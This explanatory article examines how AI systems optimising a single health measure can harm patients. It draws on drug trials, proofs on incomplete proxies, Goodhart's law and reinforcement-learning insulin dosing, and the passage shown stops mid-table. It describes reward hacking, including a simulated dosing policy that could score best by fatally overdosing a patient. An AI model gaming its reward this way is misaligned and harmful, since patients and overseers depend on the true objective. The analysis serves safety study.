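# Optimising a single health measure versus assessing overall health in AI systems

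## How treating one measurement can harm the patient

AI systems that recommend or choose medical treatment are built to improve something measurable, such as a blood-sugar reading, survival to the end of a hospital stay, or a doctor's mark for a written answer. Optimising a single health measure means choosing whatever improves that number the most. Assessing overall health means judging how a patient is doing across everything that matters to them, including how long they live, their symptoms, what they can still do for themselves, and the trouble and expense of treatment. Improving the measure usually improves overall health too, which is why doctors measure blood sugar. But sometimes the measure improves while the patient gets worse, and the people in charge may not notice because they are watching the measure.

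### A system that lowers blood sugar

An AI system might adjust a woman's drugs for type 2 diabetes, a disease in which blood sugar stays too high. Its only task is to lower her average blood sugar. Doctors track this average with a blood test for glycated haemoglobin, a percentage that reflects sugar levels over the previous two to three months.

More medication will usually bring the percentage down. It can also push her blood sugar too low (hypoglycaemia), which can make her confused or unconscious, or kill her. She may gain weight. She may have to test her blood several times a day, attend more appointments and pay for more medicines, and a drug that helps her diabetes may interfere with the treatment of another disease. None of this lowers the system's score, and a night of dangerously low sugar even improves it, because low readings pull the average down.

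The *objective* of an AI system is what it is set to maximise or minimise, here the woman's average blood sugar. Many systems are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which they learn, by trial or from records of past decisions, to collect as much reward as possible. The *reward* is a number the system receives during training, which in this case might go up whenever her blood sugar goes down. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation, such as how much insulin to give at a certain reading. Researchers have built such policies for automated insulin dosing.

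Average blood sugar is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, which is a longer life with fewer of the complications of diabetes. The woman's weight, her money and her risk of collapse are *omitted factors* because they matter to her but are not included in the objective. A *side effect* is a change in an omitted factor caused by pursuing the objective. The term is broader here than on a medicine's leaflet because it includes financial effects as well as physical ones. Health economists have a measure designed to capture more, the quality-adjusted life year, but a blood test is far easier to collect.

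This problem can arise without a computer. For decades, doctors have treated patients to improve a single measurement, and in a few cases they tested the practice on thousands of patients and recorded how many died.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors often have extra, early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats and good reason to hope that the drugs would thereby prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether they did.

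The trial enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Veeva's registry page *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes a preliminary phase in which doctors gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only responders went on to the randomised comparison, so the drugs had already worked in these patients as judged by the number of extra beats.

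Doctors stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other problems that doctors might have taken as a warning, such as fainting, heart failure and non-fatal repeat heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who tracked all of them but didn't count deaths would have missed the harm.

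The investigators continued the trial with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent reappraisal, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied. A measurement can mislead in one group of patients and work well enough in another, and CAST's results don't show which it does in patients unlike those it studied.

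### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers call such a measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. It is a laboratory value or sign that a trial uses in place of an outcome that affects patients directly, such as death or disability. Researchers use surrogates because they give results sooner. Extra heartbeats show up on a day's recording, while a difference in deaths may take years and thousands of patients to appear.

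A surrogate normally earns its place by prediction. People with more extra beats die sooner, people with higher blood sugar have more heart attacks, and it seems to follow that lowering the number will lower the risk. The inference can fail, and a simple sum helps to show where:

change in outcome = (change in the measure × effect of the measure on the outcome) + effect of the treatment by other routes

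Changing a measure does not help the patient if the measure has no effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats, for example, might be a sign of damaged heart muscle and play no part in causing death, in which case suppressing them would not by itself prevent any deaths. Even when the measure does matter, the treatment may also act on the body in other ways. Encainide and flecainide block the sodium channels through which electrical signals spread across the whole heart, including the parts that were beating normally. If these other effects are harmful enough, they outweigh the benefit of changing the measure.

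CAST narrows the possible explanations a little. If the extra beats had simply been irrelevant, a drug that only removed them would not have changed the number of deaths. Deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must have done harm in some other way, which the investigators could not identify.

### Driving blood sugar towards normal

The trial closest to the imaginary system is ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes), in which doctors were asked to get glycated haemoglobin below a set figure by almost any available means. The trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Their average age was 62 and their median glycated haemoglobin was 8.1%. They were randomly assigned to intensive therapy, with a target below 6.0%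 (the normal range), or standard therapy, with a target between 7.0 and 7.9%.

Intensive therapy lowered the median measurement to 6.4% within a year and kept it there, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients died in the intensive group, compared with 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive therapy, or one extra death for every 95 people treated for three and a half years. The institute behind the trial ended the intensive regimen in February 2008, 17 months early.

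Most of the omitted factors on the imaginary patient's list also changed. Each year, 3.1% of patients in the intensive group had episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% in the standard group. After three years, the intensive group had gained an average of 3.5 kg and the standard group 0.4 kg. Doctors changed the intensive group's drugs or doses 4.4 times a year, compared with 2.0 times for the standard group. They saw the intensive group monthly at first and then every two months, and the standard group every four months.

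The trial's main outcome was already broader than a single measurement. It combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes, counting whichever came first in each patient. Patients on intensive therapy had slightly fewer of these events, 352 against 371, a difference that chance could easily explain. They had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more cardiovascular deaths, and the two counted equally in the combined outcome. The independent committee that stopped the trial also kept a separate count of deaths from any cause.

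The trial did not establish why more people died. Hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) is a common explanation, and a recent review, *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*, calls it the likely driver. The trial report gives this little support. Its reviewers judged one death in each group to be probably related to low blood sugar, and exploratory analyses of low blood sugar, weight gain and particular drugs did not explain the difference in deaths. Gerstein and colleagues list the speed of the fall in blood sugar, the level reached and unknown drug interactions among the possible causes, but warn that the trial's design cannot separate them.

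Earlier observational studies had linked each extra percentage point of glycated haemoglobin with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. If that link were entirely causal, the 1.1-point gap between the groups in ACCORD should have cut the death rate by about 13%. It rose by 22%, so the treatment's other effects would have had to raise it by roughly 40% (1.22 divided by 0.87). If people with high blood sugar instead die sooner largely because they are sicker in other ways, lowering their blood sugar prevents fewer deaths, and a smaller harm from the treatment's other effects would explain the result. We cannot tell from ACCORD which explanation is right. The 22% estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 1% to a 46% rise in deaths.

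Later analyses suggest less harm. A follow-up to about nine years from the start, *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, found no lasting difference in deaths from any cause, though some excess of cardiovascular deaths remained. The title of a reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, claims a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That claim depends on a statistical model of the effects of switching, so the unadjusted comparison between the groups should probably carry more weight.

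### The same reading with no extra deaths

ADVANCE, a trial of similar size that reported in the same month as ACCORD, did not find excess deaths. *Intensive Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (Patel, MacMahon and colleagues, 2008) describes its 11,140 patients with type 2 diabetes in 20 countries. The intensive group took gliclazide, a drug that makes the body release more insulin, and any other treatment needed to bring their HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, to 6.5% or less. After a median of five years, average HbA1c was 6.5% in the intensive group and 7.3% in the standard group. In the intensive group 8.9% of patients died, compared with 9.6% in the standard group, a difference well within chance. New or worsening kidney disease was less common in the intensive group, at 4.1% compared with 5.2%.

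The gain had a price. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 2.7% of the intensive group against 1.5%, slightly more of them went into hospital for one reason or another, and each attended 31 study visits on average where a standard patient attended 11. (Servier, which makes gliclazide, was the main funder. The investigators state that they designed, ran and analysed the trial independently of it.)

The intensive groups in the two trials reached almost the same glycated haemoglobin level, 6.4% and 6.5%, but deaths rose by a fifth in one trial and not in the other. The trials also differed in their patients, drugs and pace of treatment. ACCORD's intensive group started at a higher level and dropped about 1.4 points in the first four months. A system rewarded only for the final reading would have scored the two strategies almost equally.

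How a patient reaches a given HbA1c level seems to matter outside trials too. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* followed more than 15,000 people with type 2 diabetes for about seven years. A level below 6.5% was associated with a 16% higher risk of death, but only among people taking drugs that can cause hypoglycaemia. The study was observational, and doctors may give these drugs to sicker patients, so it doesn't establish causation. The finding is consistent with the contrast between the two trials.

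### A target that saved lives

Treating to a single target can still be good medicine. In SPRINT (the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial), doctors aimed for a systolic pressure, the higher of the two figures in a blood-pressure reading, below either 120 or 140. According to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*, the trial had 9,361 participants aged 50 and over with raised cardiovascular risk. Those with the lower target took an average of 2.8 blood-pressure drugs, compared with 1.8 in the other group, and after a year their mean pressure was 121, compared with 136.

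This trial also stopped early, because the lower target was so beneficial. *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (SPRINT Research Group, 2015) reported fewer major cardiovascular events and fewer deaths from any cause with the lower target. In the final figures, given in Empendium's *Publications of the Week, July 28*, the death rate was 1.06% a year with the lower target and 1.41% with the higher one. Patients over 75, who might be expected to tolerate the treatment worst, did at least as well as the rest. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* adds that mild cognitive impairment became less common, which was a beneficial side effect.

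*The Effects of Intensive Blood Pressure Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, an analysis of the trial's data, found that intensive treatment also raised the risks of serious episodes of low blood pressure and of acute kidney failure by about 65% each. Serious adverse events of all kinds were only slightly more common, affecting 38.3% of patients treated intensively and 37.1% of those given standard treatment, according to *Intensive Blood Pressure Treatment May Be Beneficial* (Neurology Reviews, 2015). Most people would accept those risks for a quarter fewer deaths. Someone who lives alone and is terrified of fainting might not, and the average result can't show whether the treatment is right for her.

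There is good evidence for the lower blood pressure target, but not for all patients. SPRINT excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke, and *Interpreting SPRINT* notes that a similar trial in type 2 diabetes showed no significant benefit. When *Efficacy and safety of intensive vs. standard blood pressure control* pooled the trials, intensive control reduced deaths by 14%, but the result was no longer statistically significant if either SPRINT or another trial, ESPRIT, was removed.

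In terms of the sum above, blood pressure looks like a measure that lies on the causal path, with other harms from treatment that are small compared with the benefit, at least in the patients SPRINT enrolled. Blood pressure fell as intended, but so did extra heartbeats in CAST and blood sugar in ACCORD, so nobody could have learned this from the readings alone. The investigators could tell the good target from the bad ones because they also counted deaths and adverse events, which were not treatment targets.

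### One patient, five guidelines

Each of these trials tested one target, but many patients, particularly old ones, have several diseases, each with its own targets. In the United States, clinical practice guidelines, in which professional bodies recommend how to treat a condition, mostly deal with a single disease. Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) asked in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* what would happen if a doctor followed every guideline that applied to a patient.

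They invented a 79-year-old woman with five common conditions of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis (weak bones), osteoarthritis (worn joints) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting obstruction of the airways). They combined the guidelines' recommendations for these conditions into one treatment plan. Where the guidelines left a choice, they chose generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and the options with the least risk of harm, so the plan is close to the least demanding one the guidelines allow.

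It has her taking 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times between seven in the morning and eleven at night. After one of them, a weekly tablet for her bones, she has to sit upright for half an hour. She also has 14 other things to do or avoid, from checking her feet to following a diet low in salt and saturated fat. Without insurance the drugs would cost her $406.45 a month.

The recommendations also interfere with each other. Naproxen, for her joints, can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. The diuretic can raise her blood sugar, though probably not by much, and may make one of her diabetes drugs less effective. Taking naproxen with the aspirin in her diabetes regimen makes bleeding more likely. Omeprazole, the most expensive item on the list at $93.99 a month, is there to protect her stomach from the arthritis treatment. If diabetes has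 damaged the nerves in her feet, she also faces conflicting advice on weight-bearing exercise. The osteoporosis guideline recommends it, but the diabetes guideline cautions that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

Each recommendation makes sense for the disease it addresses, but none of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed discussed the burden of the whole treatment on patients and their caregivers. Only the diabetes guideline compared how long a treatment takes to help with the patient's life expectancy.

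No real patient followed this plan, which was based on guidelines from 2005 or earlier. It shows what the guidelines require when combined, but not how much harm they do in practice, where doctors routinely depart from them. Boyd and colleagues worried that departing from them would become harder because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was moving towards paying doctors partly by how consistently they met standards of care for single diseases. A doctor who spared this woman the naproxen or accepted a higher blood sugar might be treating her well but would score worse. Boyd and colleagues feared that patients who could not or should not meet the standards would become "medical hot potatoes", patients whom doctors would be financially better off without.

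## Why an optimiser sacrifices what its objective leaves out

The extra deaths in CAST and ACCORD might have come from particular drugs or from the pace of treatment, since ADVANCE reached almost the same blood sugar as ACCORD without extra deaths. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked more generally under what conditions pursuing an objective that leaves out something important must end badly, whatever drug or method is used.

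They answered with a mathematical model. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, can measure the quality of users' engagement at some expense, and can hardly measure the community's well-being at all. The model can also describe a patient, although some of its assumptions fit patients badly.

### The model

The model represents the state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each factor people care about. For a patient, the factors might be blood-sugar control, strength, mood and free time, each scored so that higher is better. Every factor has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

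The utility function U turns the whole list of factors into one number for how good the state is. U rises whenever one factor rises and the others stay the same. For a patient, U is overall health.

Some combinations of scores are impossible because money, time and the body's reserves are limited. A second function, C, measures how much of these resources a state requires, and a state is possible only if C is zero or less. C also rises with every factor. Once the patient reaches the limit, one factor can rise only if another falls.

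The optimiser is whatever system is changing the patient's state. It works towards a proxy rather than U. The proxy rises with each of only J of the L factors and omits the rest. From a given starting state, the optimiser can take any route through the possible states, but in the long run it raises the proxy as high as it can go. The model contains no measurement error, and every factor in the proxy matters to the patient, so any harm must come from the omission.

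By Theorem 1, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every factor omitted from its objective is at its minimum value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the optimiser has settled while the patient still has some free time, which the proxy omits. Taking away a little of that time leaves the proxy unchanged but lowers C, which makes room to improve her blood-sugar control slightly and so raise the proxy. The original state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, and the optimiser would not have settled there. The argument works for any omitted factor above its floor, however much it matters to her, so the optimiser would take her last free hour for an improvement in blood sugar too small to notice.

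Theorem 1 does not show that she ends up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the gains in the proxy could outweigh everything lost elsewhere.

### Four factors and a limit

A small example, adapted from one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give about a website, illustrates the trade-off. A patient has four factors of equal value, and her overall health is their sum. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can go below zero. Because the scores are squared, each further gain uses more of the 100 units. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while going from 9 to 10 uses 19.

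If the proxy includes one factor, the optimiser raises it to 10, which uses all 100 units and leaves the other three at zero. Her total is 10. If the proxy is the sum of two factors, each ends at about 7.1 and the total is 14.1. With three factors, the total is 17.3. With all four, each ends at 5 and the total is 20, the highest possible.

Suppose she starts with 4 in each factor, a total of 16. That uses 64 units and leaves 36 spare. In the table, the optimiser is assumed to spend the spare units before it takes anything from the omitted factors.

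| Factors in the proxy | Total when the spare units run out | Final total | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19.2 | 10.0 | −6.0 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| Three | 19.9 | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| Four | 20.0 | 20.0 | +4.0 |

Optimising even the one-factor proxy helps her at first. It raises that factor from 4 to 7.2 without lowering the other three, which brings her total close to the best possible. After that, every gain lowers the other three. If they fall evenly, her total is back to 16 when the favoured factor reaches 9.2, and raising that factor the last 0.8 points, to 10, lowers her total by another 6.

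### When a loss is certain

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy is sure to do harm. Choose any level of overall health, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an optimiser with any incomplete proxy will eventually push the patient below that level if two things are true. An omitted factor must be able to fall far enough. And the states that are affordable under C and at least as good as the chosen level must form a *compact* set, which roughly means that nobody can keep going in one direction for ever without either running out of resources or making the patient worse than the chosen level. (The theorem also holds in reverse. If the sets are not all compact, some incomplete proxy escapes the guarantee.)

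The possible states in which the patient's overall health is at or above the chosen level form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, lowering an omitted factor a little frees resources that can be spent on a factor in the proxy. The proxy score is then higher than that of any state in the set, so the new state must lie outside it, and the patient's overall health is below the chosen level. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass this point.

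Diminishing returns are usually enough to make the sets compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a factor as the extra utility gained by spending one more unit of resource on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the factor improves, and a couple of technical conditions hold, the theorem applies. Returns diminish this way in much of medicine, where the first drug for a condition does more than the fourth.

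The other requirement, that an omitted factor can fall far enough, is easier to overlook. The philosopher Neth illustrates it in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two factors, x and y, of equal value. They must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can go below zero. Both start at 2, for a total of 4. Optimising a proxy that includes only x raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to zero, so the total rises slightly. The sets are compact and y is as low as it can go, but there is no overall loss because y could not fall far enough to outweigh the gain in x.

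Lowering the floor on y can turn the gain into a loss. If y can fall to −1, x ends at 4.29 and the total is 3.29, less than at the start. If y can fall to −10, x reaches 4.32 and the total is −5.7. x can never pass 4.33 however far y falls, so lowering the floor further reduces the total without limit. The three-factor proxy in the table ended in a gain for the same reason as Neth's first case, which is that the omitted factor could not fall below zero.

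The worst that can happen depends on which factor the objective leaves out. A patient whose treatment takes up all her free time is miserable but alive, whereas a system that relieves pain with opioids can kill the patient if its objective leaves out breathing.

Neth's second objection is that the compactness condition is too strong, because it fails for any utility function with a lowest possible value. If death is the worst outcome for a patient and has a finite score, Theorem 2 does not apply to her, although an optimiser could still kill her. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted factor is above its minimum today and that every possible state with that factor at its minimum is worse than today's. Actual Balance and Theorem 1 together imply that an optimiser that converges must leave the patient worse off than if it had done nothing.

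Breathing plainly meets the condition, but milder factors may not. In the four-factor example, the best state with one factor at zero totals 17.3, more than the patient's starting 16, so Actual Balance fails and the three-factor proxy helps her. If she starts with 4.5 in every factor, a total of 18, Actual Balance holds and every incomplete proxy in the table ends up harming her. People already in good all-round health have more to lose and less to gain from an incomplete objective.

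### Where patients do not fit the model

The model assumes that all the factors compete, but health factors often improve together, as they do with exercise. *Effects of Mobile Health Care App "Asmile" on Physical Activity* cites one review that linked an extra 1,000 steps a day to 6 to 36% lower mortality and 5 to 21% less cardiovascular disease. *Dose–Response Associations Between Daily Step Count, Cardiorespiratory Fitness, and Symptoms of Depression* reports that university students who took more steps tended to be fitter and to have less depression, anxiety and stress. People who feel well probably walk more, so better health may be the cause of some of these links rather than the result, but few doctors doubt that exercise improves several aspects of health at once.

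The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because it relies on the optimiser lowering an omitted factor to free resources for the proxy. Making a patient gloomier frees no resources for lowering her blood pressure, and if gloom keeps her indoors, it makes the task harder. A system that could only suggest walks would probably improve her mood even if its objective did not include mood.

Most medical systems can do more than that, so the fact that health factors can improve together only delays the conflict. Once the patient is walking as much as she can, any further fall in her blood pressure has to come from drugs, which also affect the rest of her body. The danger therefore depends partly on which actions a system can take, and cannot be judged from its objective alone.

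The model also assumes that more of each factor is better, but blood sugar, blood pressure, weight and sleep are all best in a middle range. A designer can repair this by scoring how close each reading is to the healthy range, so that higher scores are better again. But if the objective is simply to lower average blood sugar, the optimiser will overshoot and damage the very factor it is working on. The model does not include this harm. Meanwhile, the optimiser still sacrifices the omitted factors. As Neth notes, Theorem 1 requires only that the *proxy* rises with its factors, and true utility can have any shape.

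The benefits of walking more may also level off. *Association of daily step counts and step intensity with mortality* followed American adults with fatty liver disease. Compared with people who took fewer than 4,000 steps a day, mortality was 53% lower in those who took 4,000 to 7,999, 65% lower at 8,000 to 11,999, and 55% lower at 12,000 or more. The estimates are imprecise, and the paper puts the levelling-off at around 10,000 steps. A system rewarded for step count would keep encouraging a patient to walk more past that point, taking her time and wearing her knees for no clear benefit. It would also receive the same reward for a slow step as for a brisk one. *Limitations of Daily Step Count for Assessing Health in Older Adults* notes that most of the steps older people take are at low intensity, which a step count does not record.

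Both theorems describe what happens in the long run, but not how long it takes. An optimiser that stops early may do only good. In the four-factor example, a system with a one-factor proxy that stopped at 7.2 would leave the patient with 19.2 out of a possible 20. Limits on doses and on the number of options a system can try may have the same effect by accident. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in many simulated environments and proposed a rule for when to stop.

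The difficulty is knowing that the moment has come. Someone has to notice that overall health has started to fall, and people use proxies because overall health is hard to measure. Neth adds that the damage may show up late, and that a patient can get worse for reasons unconnected with the optimiser. ACCORD stopped when it did because a committee was counting deaths separately. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own remedies are for people to keep revising the proxy or for the optimiser to leave the omitted factors alone.)

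### Goodhart's law

The rise and fall in the example belongs to a family of failures known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits Strathern with the more popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives priority to the social scientist Campbell, who studied how people exploit the measures used to judge them.

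Neither version explains how the breakdown happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come from wind speeds and school tests, but each has a medical counterpart.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. A system might try twenty drug combinations, take one blood-pressure reading for each, and keep the one with the lowest reading. That combination probably scored lowest partly because it works well and partly by luck. If readings vary by chance as much as the treatments truly differ, and both follow a bell curve, on average half of the winner's lead is luck. Any measure with error has this problem. The damage is usually mild, since the winner is still likely to be better than a combination picked at random.

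*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation moves a patient outside the range in which people learned the rule. Among people with high blood sugar, lower is generally better. Below the normal range, the brain begins to run short of fuel, and a system that keeps lowering blood sugar makes the patient worse with every step. A rule may also fail at the extremes because it was too simple, as when it assumes a straight-line relationship where the real one is curved.

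Both of these can occur when a system only selects among existing options, but *causal* failure requires it to intervene. Fever is a sign of infection, but a drug that lowers the temperature does not kill the bacteria, and afterwards the temperature is a poorer guide to how ill the patient is. Suppressing extra heartbeats in CAST may have been partly a mistake of this kind.

*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. The US agency that runs Medicare used to base part of its payments to hospitals on patients' pain scores. It stopped because of growing concern that the scores encouraged doctors to over-prescribe opioids, according to *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*. New Zealand set its hospitals a six-hour target for stays in emergency departments, and *Games People Play* discusses how hospitals gamed it.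 But *Beyond Targets* notes that the studies that found perverse effects from such targets also found real improvements.

The mechanisms often work together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that they do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation is not always worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy can fail even without noise or opponents. While there are spare resources, the factor being optimised and the patient's overall health rise together, so data collected then would show a strong correlation. The correlation reverses when the spare resources run out. Neth suggests that correlations between a proxy and the real goal disappear under optimisation because the optimiser takes resources from the factors the proxy omits.

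### Including every factor

The obvious remedy is to include every factor. In the table, the proxy with all four factors gave the best possible total, but it also weighted them correctly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every factor and increase when any factor increases, but trade the factors off at the wrong rates.

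Suppose the proxy in the four-factor example includes all four factors but weights the first factor five times as heavily as each of the others. The optimiser takes the first factor to 9.4 and leaves the others at 1.9 each. The total is 15.1, so a patient who began at 16 is worse off, even though the objective included everything she cares about.

Cross and colleagues worked out how bad this can get using the *Pareto front*, the set of options in which no factor can be improved without worsening another. An optimiser whose proxy rises with every factor always heads for some point on the front, so it will not waste resources or neglect an improvement that worsens no other factor. But which point it reaches depends on how the proxy trades the factors off against each other. Their Theorem 6.1 shows that, for any bounded set of possible states and any point on the front, some proxy that rises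 with every factor drives the optimiser to exactly that point, even if it is the one people like least. In the example, the worst points on the front have one factor at 10 and three at zero, so a proxy that includes all four factors without any check on the trade-offs can still give the same total of 10 as a proxy that includes only one.

Testing a proxy against people's judgements does not rule out disaster either. Theorem 5.1 in the same paper covers proxies that agree with the true values almost everywhere, to within a small tolerance. However strict the test, some proxy that passes it leads to the worst possible outcome under enough optimisation. Cross and colleagues construct one by taking the true values and adding a thin spike at the worst state, which gives that state the top score. The medical equivalent would be a scoring rule that matches doctors' judgements on practically every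 patient but gives full marks to one rare combination of readings in which the patient dies. Random checks would almost never hit that combination, but a powerful enough optimiser would find it because it has the highest score.

These results prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues say. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each kind of proxy, which their model leaves out. The results also describe unlimited optimisation, and a system that can try only a few hundred treatment plans may never find the spike. A badly chosen weight is a much more ordinary mistake, and in the four-factor example a ratio of five to one was enough to turn a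 gain into a loss.

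## Simulated insulin dosing and epidemic control with a factor missing

The theorems describe optimisers of unlimited power, and researchers can't let a system dose real patients badly to see how soon the predicted harm appears, so they use simulators. There they can specify both the objective the system trains on and the objective they treat as the true one, then compare the system's scores on the two.

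### A reward made from blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and have to take it for life. Some wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. An "artificial pancreas" connects the two with an algorithm that sets the dose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained such algorithms on a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

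The simulator has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), whose meals vary at random in number, size and timing. Every five minutes, the system receives a slightly inaccurate glucose reading and chooses an insulin dose based on the previous four hours of readings and doses. In the main version, it receives no information about when the patient eats. Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient, each on about 16 years of simulated data.

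The reward at each step is minus the *Magni risk*, a published score for how dangerous a glucose level is. In the form that Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) give in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, with b as the glucose level in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and ln as the natural logarithm, it is:

risk(b) = 10 · [3.5506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The 2020 paper misplaces a bracket and a digit in its risk formula. As printed, the formula gives the lowest risk at a blood glucose of about 3 mg/dL, which is lethal. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because Fox and colleagues also report a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and only the correct formula produces those values.

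| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Risk at each reading |
|---|---|
| 50 | 56 |
| 70 | 25 |
| 140 | about 0 |
| 180 | 3.5 |
| 280 | 25 |
| 400 | 56 |

The usual healthy range for blood sugar is 70 to 180 mg/dL. A reading of 70 scores as badly as one of 280, although 280 is twice as far from 140, and a reading of 50 scores as badly as one of 400. The score deliberately penalises low blood sugar more heavily because it can kill quickly, while the complications of high blood sugar build up over time.

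The formula therefore weighs the harm of low glucose against the harm of high glucose. It penalises five minutes at 50 mg/dL as much as 80 minutes at 180 mg/dL. Fox and colleagues had tried simpler rewards, such as time spent in the healthy range and distance from a target level, and preferred this one because it led to less hypoglycaemia. That is a sensible clinical reason, but patients may not accept the same trade-off. Emerson and colleagues have since designed a controller that patients can adjust to their own glucose goals.

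### When an early death scores best

The reward at each step is zero when glucose is about 139 mg/dL and negative at every other reading. A simulated run ends if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL, since the patient would be dead or close to it, and the losses then stop. A system that maximises total reward may therefore do best by killing the simulated patient quickly.

A patient whose blood glucose stayed at 180 mg/dL, the top of the healthy range, for ten days would lose about 3.5 points at each of 2,880 readings, or roughly 10,000 in total. If an insulin overdose lowered her glucose steadily from 180 to 10 in three hours, she would lose fewer than 2,000, even though she would pass through the most dangerous levels.

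That sum counts all the readings equally, but Fox and colleagues made each reward count 1% less for every five minutes it lay in the future, a common practice called discounting. At that rate, staying at 180 for ever loses only about 350 points, while the overdose loses about 1,300, so the overdose is no longer worthwhile. The system would still score better by overdosing a patient whose sugar it controlled badly, because a patient stuck at 400 would lose it about 5,600 points. Early in training a system controls every patient badly, so that is when an early death would gain it the most.

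Fox and colleagues saw the problem and subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose left the range of 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. They compared training with and without this penalty on six of the patients, counting a ten-day run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. The penalty cut such failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%. The comparison does not separate failures caused by the flaw from those caused by ordinary dosing mistakes, because penalizing lethal readings discourages both.

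They used a different fix when they adapted a trained policy to a new patient. They dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward, so that any reading between about 36 and 573 mg/dL earned a positive reward and keeping the patient alive increased the total. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) combines the two ideas by giving up to 1,000 points for each step and subtracting 15,000 for a reading of 39 mg/dL or lower.

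These repairs are easy once somebody has noticed the flaw, but it can't be detected from the reward alone. If a policy learned to end runs early, its score would rise, just as it would in successful training.

### Fewer lows and slightly more highs

Fox and colleagues compared their system with a standard controller of the kind used in commercial pumps, which sets the dose based on how far glucose is from a target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. They also simulated a patient who doses by hand, following a doctor's rules. Some versions required the patient to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrates. The researchers tuned both controllers to minimise Magni risk, so the choice of measure does not favour reinforcement learning.

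| Method | Patient announces meals | Median risk | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller | No | 8.86 | 1.98% | 24.71% | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 6.50 | 0.73% | 26.17% | 0.07% |
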